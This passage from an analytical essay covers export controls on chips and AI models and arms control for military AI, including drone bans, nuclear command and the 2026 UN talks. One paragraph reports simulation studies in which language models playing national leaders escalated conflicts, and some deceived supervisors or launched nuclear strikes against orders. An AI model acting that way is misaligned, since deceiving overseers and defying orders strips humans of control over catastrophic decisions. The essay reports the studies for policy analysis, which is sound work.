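The claim that controls speed up self-sufficiency is harder to test. Miller reported in September 2022, a month before the broad controls, that China was already spending billions of dollars on a domestic chip industry, so the controls cannot have started that effort. They may have accelerated it, but Washington had already cut off Huawei and other firms, which makes a clean comparison impossible. The most direct measure would be China's output of advanced chipmaking equipment, compared with its plans before the controls. The performance of Chinese models and the smuggling of American chips are not substitutes for that measure. There is strong evidence that the controls have not locked China out, but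 it does not show whether they have brought Chinese self-sufficiency closer.

### Controls on trained models

Chip controls do little once a model exists, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Lamberth and Scharre noted that open-source equivalents of GPT-3, a language model, and DALL·E, an image generator, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, but someone leaked it on the message board 4chan. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggested export controls on models built for risky uses, such as cyber security or designing chemical compounds, or on any model above a certain compute threshold.

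The US government has since used export controls in this way. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode and treats the government's new powers over model releases as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. There is no evidence that the 2023 article influenced the Commerce Department's decision.

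The case shows that export controls can quickly take a trained American model off the market, but they can't do the same to a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes. The Next Web (October 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test even after the company removed cyberattack material from its training. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Lamberth and Scharre's fifth proposal would not have stopped that release, and only the chip controls could have made such a model harder to train.

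## Arms control for military AI

Lamberth and Scharre argued that a ban on every military use of AI would not work, but that states might be able to limit particular uses. They first made the case in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, which CNAS released on 12 October 2022. A shorter, updated version followed in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI, helped pay for both. The Org dates Lamberth's departure from CNAS to 2023, but she had probably left by the time the 2022 report came out, since a footnote in it calls her a former associate fellow.

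Lamberth and Scharre defined arms control as agreements between states to limit the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon. The agreement can be a treaty, an informal arrangement or a tacit understanding. It succeeds if it restrains what states do, even partly or temporarily. They considered arms control the exception among rivals, partly because an inspection that reassures one side can also reveal the other side's weaknesses.

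### Desirability and feasibility

In the CNAS report, they started from studies of past weapons regulation by two legal scholars, who both found that states hold on to effective weapons. Sean Watts had identified six properties that affect whether states can regulate a weapon: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military hospitals can treat the wounds, how much it disrupts the social or military order, and how notorious it is. Rebecca Crootof had listed eight factors for outright bans, including whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether it is the only way to achieve some goal, how narrow and clear the ban is, and which countries sign.

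Scharre and Lamberth regrouped these factors under two headings, desirability and feasibility. The main factors they added are whether a state can comply with an agreement it has made and whether other states can verify its compliance.

Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, the danger of setting off a crisis or an arms race, and threats to the political order. Such a threat may explain why medieval popes banned the crossbow, which let a barely trained commoner kill a knight.

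The feasibility of arms control depends on four things. States need a clear line between what they may and may not do. Their forces must be able to observe those limits in war. Each state needs a way to check whether the others comply, through inspectors, satellites or spies. Finally, arms control is more feasible when it depends on the consent of fewer states, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union could make complicated missile treaties work.

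Military value matters most in the framework, but the factors have no weights, so there is no way to tell how horrible a weapon must be before states will give up a useful one. Scharre and Lamberth also chose the factors knowing which agreements had lasted. The framework is therefore better for explaining the past than for predicting what states will do about AI, although it is still useful for finding weaknesses in a proposal.

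### Gas, lasers, submarines and bombers

States have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because no other weapon gives a state the same power. Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome. It still had some military value because it forced soldiers to fight in masks, which slowed them down and worsened their aim.

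In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used any chemical weapons on the battlefield. Each expected the enemy to reply in kind, and they had a limit that everybody understood. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Scharre and Lamberth quoted, pointed out that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and when that "no gas" avoids.

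The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is narrower, covering only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so they give up little. Because the ban defines these weapons by purpose rather than power, technical progress does not make its wording obsolete. The CNAS paper acknowledges that the moral logic is odd, because it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one.

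Limits on submarine warfare failed because crews could not comply. The law of naval war required an attacker to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give the warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew. German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, and the US Navy ordered it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

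Britain and Germany also tried to spare each other's cities at the start of the Second World War, while bombing military targets nearby. On 24 August 1940 some German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side held back again.

Lamberth and Scharre concluded from such cases that reciprocity, the expectation that an enemy will answer a violation with one of its own, matters much more than an agreement's legal status. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War but have kept informal agreements on missile exports. Syria's Bashar al-Assad gassed people who could not retaliate. Lamberth and Scharre also cited James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

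The bombing of London complicates this conclusion. Fear of retaliation restrained both air forces for months, until a navigation error led to reprisals that grew into a campaign against cities. Reciprocity seems to protect an agreement only while violations are rare and both sides can recognise an accident. This is a particular problem for AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that a state whose AI system attacks by mistake may be unable to explain the failure convincingly or promise that it won't happen again.

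### Three obstacles and four ways to verify

Lamberth and Scharre saw three obstacles specific to AI. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Civilian companies develop most of it, many countries have it, and nobody can define it sharply enough for a ban on AI to work like a ban on poison gas. They compared a pledge to forgo AI to nineteenth-century states pledging to do without industry. Those states did, however, agree to limit particular industrial weapons, such as exploding bullets.

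AI is also still developing, which makes arms control easier in some ways and harder in others. States give up a weapon more easily before their armies depend on it. But they may refuse to give up something whose value they don't yet know, especially if they believe exaggerated claims about it. They may also write rules that later technology makes useless. Before the First World War, states banned gas only in projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 and claimed to be within the law.

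The third obstacle is verification. A "smart" missile can look exactly like a "dumb" one, because the difference is in the software. Lamberth and Scharre described four ways around this.

States could let foreign inspectors examine their weapons' software, but the inspectors might learn military secrets, and the inspected state could install different software after they left. Devices that detect software changes would help, but a routine update just before a war might then look like a violation. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job. Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that used neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They know of no comparable test for AI and do not think methods for interpreting neural networks are mature enough to provide one.

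States could instead limit features that anyone can see and that are hard to change, such as a weapon's size, range or payload. Cold War treaties did this by limiting whole classes of missile, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The drawback, which Lamberth and Scharre hardly discussed, is that states must give up weapons that do not worry them to control the ones that do.

A third approach is to regulate behaviour, such as how an unmanned warship acts near other ships. This works only where other states can observe the behaviour, and here too a software update can change it quickly.

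The last is to restrict computing power, through the chip controls at the centre of their 2023 compute strategy. Cheaper training and leaked models weaken this approach, which also affects few weapons. Scharre said in an interview, Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), that such controls leave 99 percent of AI applications alone, which he saw as an advantage. That 99 percent probably includes the software on a small drone, which has to run on a computer the drone can carry. The compute strategy is the longest part of the 2023 recommendations, yet it would do little about the autonomous weapons that worry campaigners most.

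### Small drones and nuclear command

Lamberth and Scharre used small anti-personnel drones to illustrate limits on physical features. If states feared swarms of these drones, they could ban all small armed drones, because a rule that allowed only unintelligent ones would be hard to verify. Lamberth and Scharre did not test this idea against their other criteria, and it does badly on most of them.

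Autonomous drones have high military value. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that drones were heavily used there, that innovation was rapid, and that developers were turning to autonomy in response to jamming. A drone that can find its target alone still works when it loses contact with its pilot. The horribleness of these weapons is harder to judge. A small explosive charge wounds people in familiar ways, unlike gas or a blinding laser, so the case for a ban depends on whether a swarm can tell soldiers from civilians and on the fear of mass attacks.

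"No armed small drones" would be a fairly clear rule once states agreed on what weight counts as small. Complying with it would be difficult because front-line units have their own drones and can fit explosives to civilian models. In the Second World War, by contrast, governments kept their gas in central stockpiles, where no junior officer could decide to use it. Verification would be partial, because anyone can see an armed drone in use, but no one can tell what a warehouse of civilian drones is for by looking at it. A great many states would also have to agree, since the technology is cheap and widely sold.

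The ban solves the software problem by forbidding remotely piloted drones along with autonomous ones, but this also makes it less desirable. An army would have to give up a weapon it relies on now to prevent one it fears. An army in the middle of a drone war is unlikely to accept that, and reciprocity gives it no reason to, since each side expects the other to keep using drones.

AI in nuclear command is almost the opposite case, and states have strong reasons to want a limit on it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm instead of an attack. Fujimoto and Benz tell the story to show the value of human control.

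They also describe simulations in which language models acted as national leaders. All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024 tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. Developers have since replaced these models, and a simulation is weak evidence about a real command system, but the results make a limit more desirable.

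Most of the feasibility criteria also favour a limit on AI in nuclear command. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, the rule that a human must authorise every launch is short, and governments already keep these forces under central control. But Lamberth and Scharre acknowledged that adversaries could not see whether a state was obeying the rule. Inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret systems, and the country could change the software after they left.

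A state may still keep humans in charge for its own safety, and the United States declared such a policy in 2022, but other states have to take that restraint on trust. The rule may also be less clear than it sounds. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the US Defense Department plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network in which AI sorts information for commanders. A president could then personally authorise a launch based on a warning that AI had selected.

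### Smaller steps

Lamberth and Scharre recommended modest steps. They wanted officials, academics, engineers and technology companies from rival countries to discuss how militaries might use AI, preferably with the United States and China in the lead. They also wanted Washington to persuade other governments to adopt principles like its own on military AI, but warned against "ethics-washing", in which institutions publish good principles and do not follow them. They expected slow progress because the leading powers had met more than 15 times on arms control between 1868 and 1938, with limited results.

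Their most specific diplomatic proposal, made in the 2023 article but not in the 2022 recommendations, is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels. It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States would agree on how these vessels should behave near other ships, and perhaps on how an armed one should signal that it is about to use force. They could write a new agreement or extend existing rules for crewed ships, such as the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea.

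This proposal fits the criteria better than a drone ban does. Other navies can watch a ship's behaviour, a few large navies could start without the others, and no state has to give up a weapon. Nobody gains from an accidental collision, so states have little motive to cheat. The same features also limit the agreement, which would reduce the risk of accidental war but would not restrain what autonomous vessels do once a war has begun.

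### The demand for a binding ban

Campaigners want much more than this. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls for binding rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It cites legal, ethical and security concerns, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable, and growing reports that armies already use such weapons.

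The history in the CNAS report supports the campaigners in two ways. Complete bans have lasted better than rules about when an army may use a weapon. The 1980 rules on where to lay landmines failed badly, while the outright ban of 1997 did much better. Armies also give up weapons more easily before they have built them into their forces, which is an argument for acting quickly.

The disagreement is about which states must join a ban for it to succeed. Scharre and Lamberth quoted Crootof's view that a ban is hard to call successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. Swissinfo noted in September 2026 that several countries had withdrawn from the landmine ban in recent years, which makes it a less encouraging example than it was in 2022.

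States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans blinding lasers. Its decisions require consensus, so any state can block them. In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At the review conference that November, around 100 countries backed a move towards binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

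The conference ended before dawn on 21 November. Løvold (2026), who writes for Lex International, a Geneva group that supports a treaty, described the last hours in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and had left its legal status open. Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

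By Lamberth and Scharre's criteria, the open legal status is the least serious part of this outcome. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because without them the text sets no limits for armies to observe. The opposition of the United States and Russia matters most, because a treaty made elsewhere could be clear and binding and still leave out two of the countries whose restraint is most needed. September's definition adds a little clarity, since states have at least agreed on what they are arguing about.

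### The case that arms control is hopeless

Fujimoto and Benz want arms control for AI, but they also describe critics' views that arms control endangers a country by exposing its weaknesses, or that it cannot change the conflicts of interest behind a war. They find biological weapons the most worrying precedent. States have never agreed on a way to verify the 1972 ban, because biological research is spread across the world, private firms do much of it, and nearly all of it has civilian uses. The same is true of AI research, and software is even harder to inspect.

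In their CNAS report, Scharre and Lamberth count the biological and chemical weapons bans among the most successful ever, even though the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing. A sceptic could answer that most states complied because they had little desire for the weapons, so arms control works only where it is hardly needed. Scharre and Lamberth concede part of this, writing that many successes involve weapons that are not particularly effective. Their best counterexample is gas, which most armies gave up although it had some military value. This shows that a moderately useful weapon can be controlled, but it offers little reassurance about autonomous drones if they prove to be very useful.

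Events since 2022 have mostly lowered the chances of a general limit on autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine has raised the military value of autonomy and is shortening the time in which armies could give it up without losing much. Reports of autonomous weapons being used in battle could also build support for a limit by making the weapons seem more horrible, as happened with gas, but they have not yet changed the US or Russian position.

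Relations between the nuclear powers have deteriorated too. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Lamberth and Scharre thought that successful agreements make later ones easier, so the two countries have lost an agreement they might have built on. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that states should begin with confidence-building measures. An agreement on autonomous vessels would be one such measure, and its prospects have suffered less because it would not require any state to give up a weapon.
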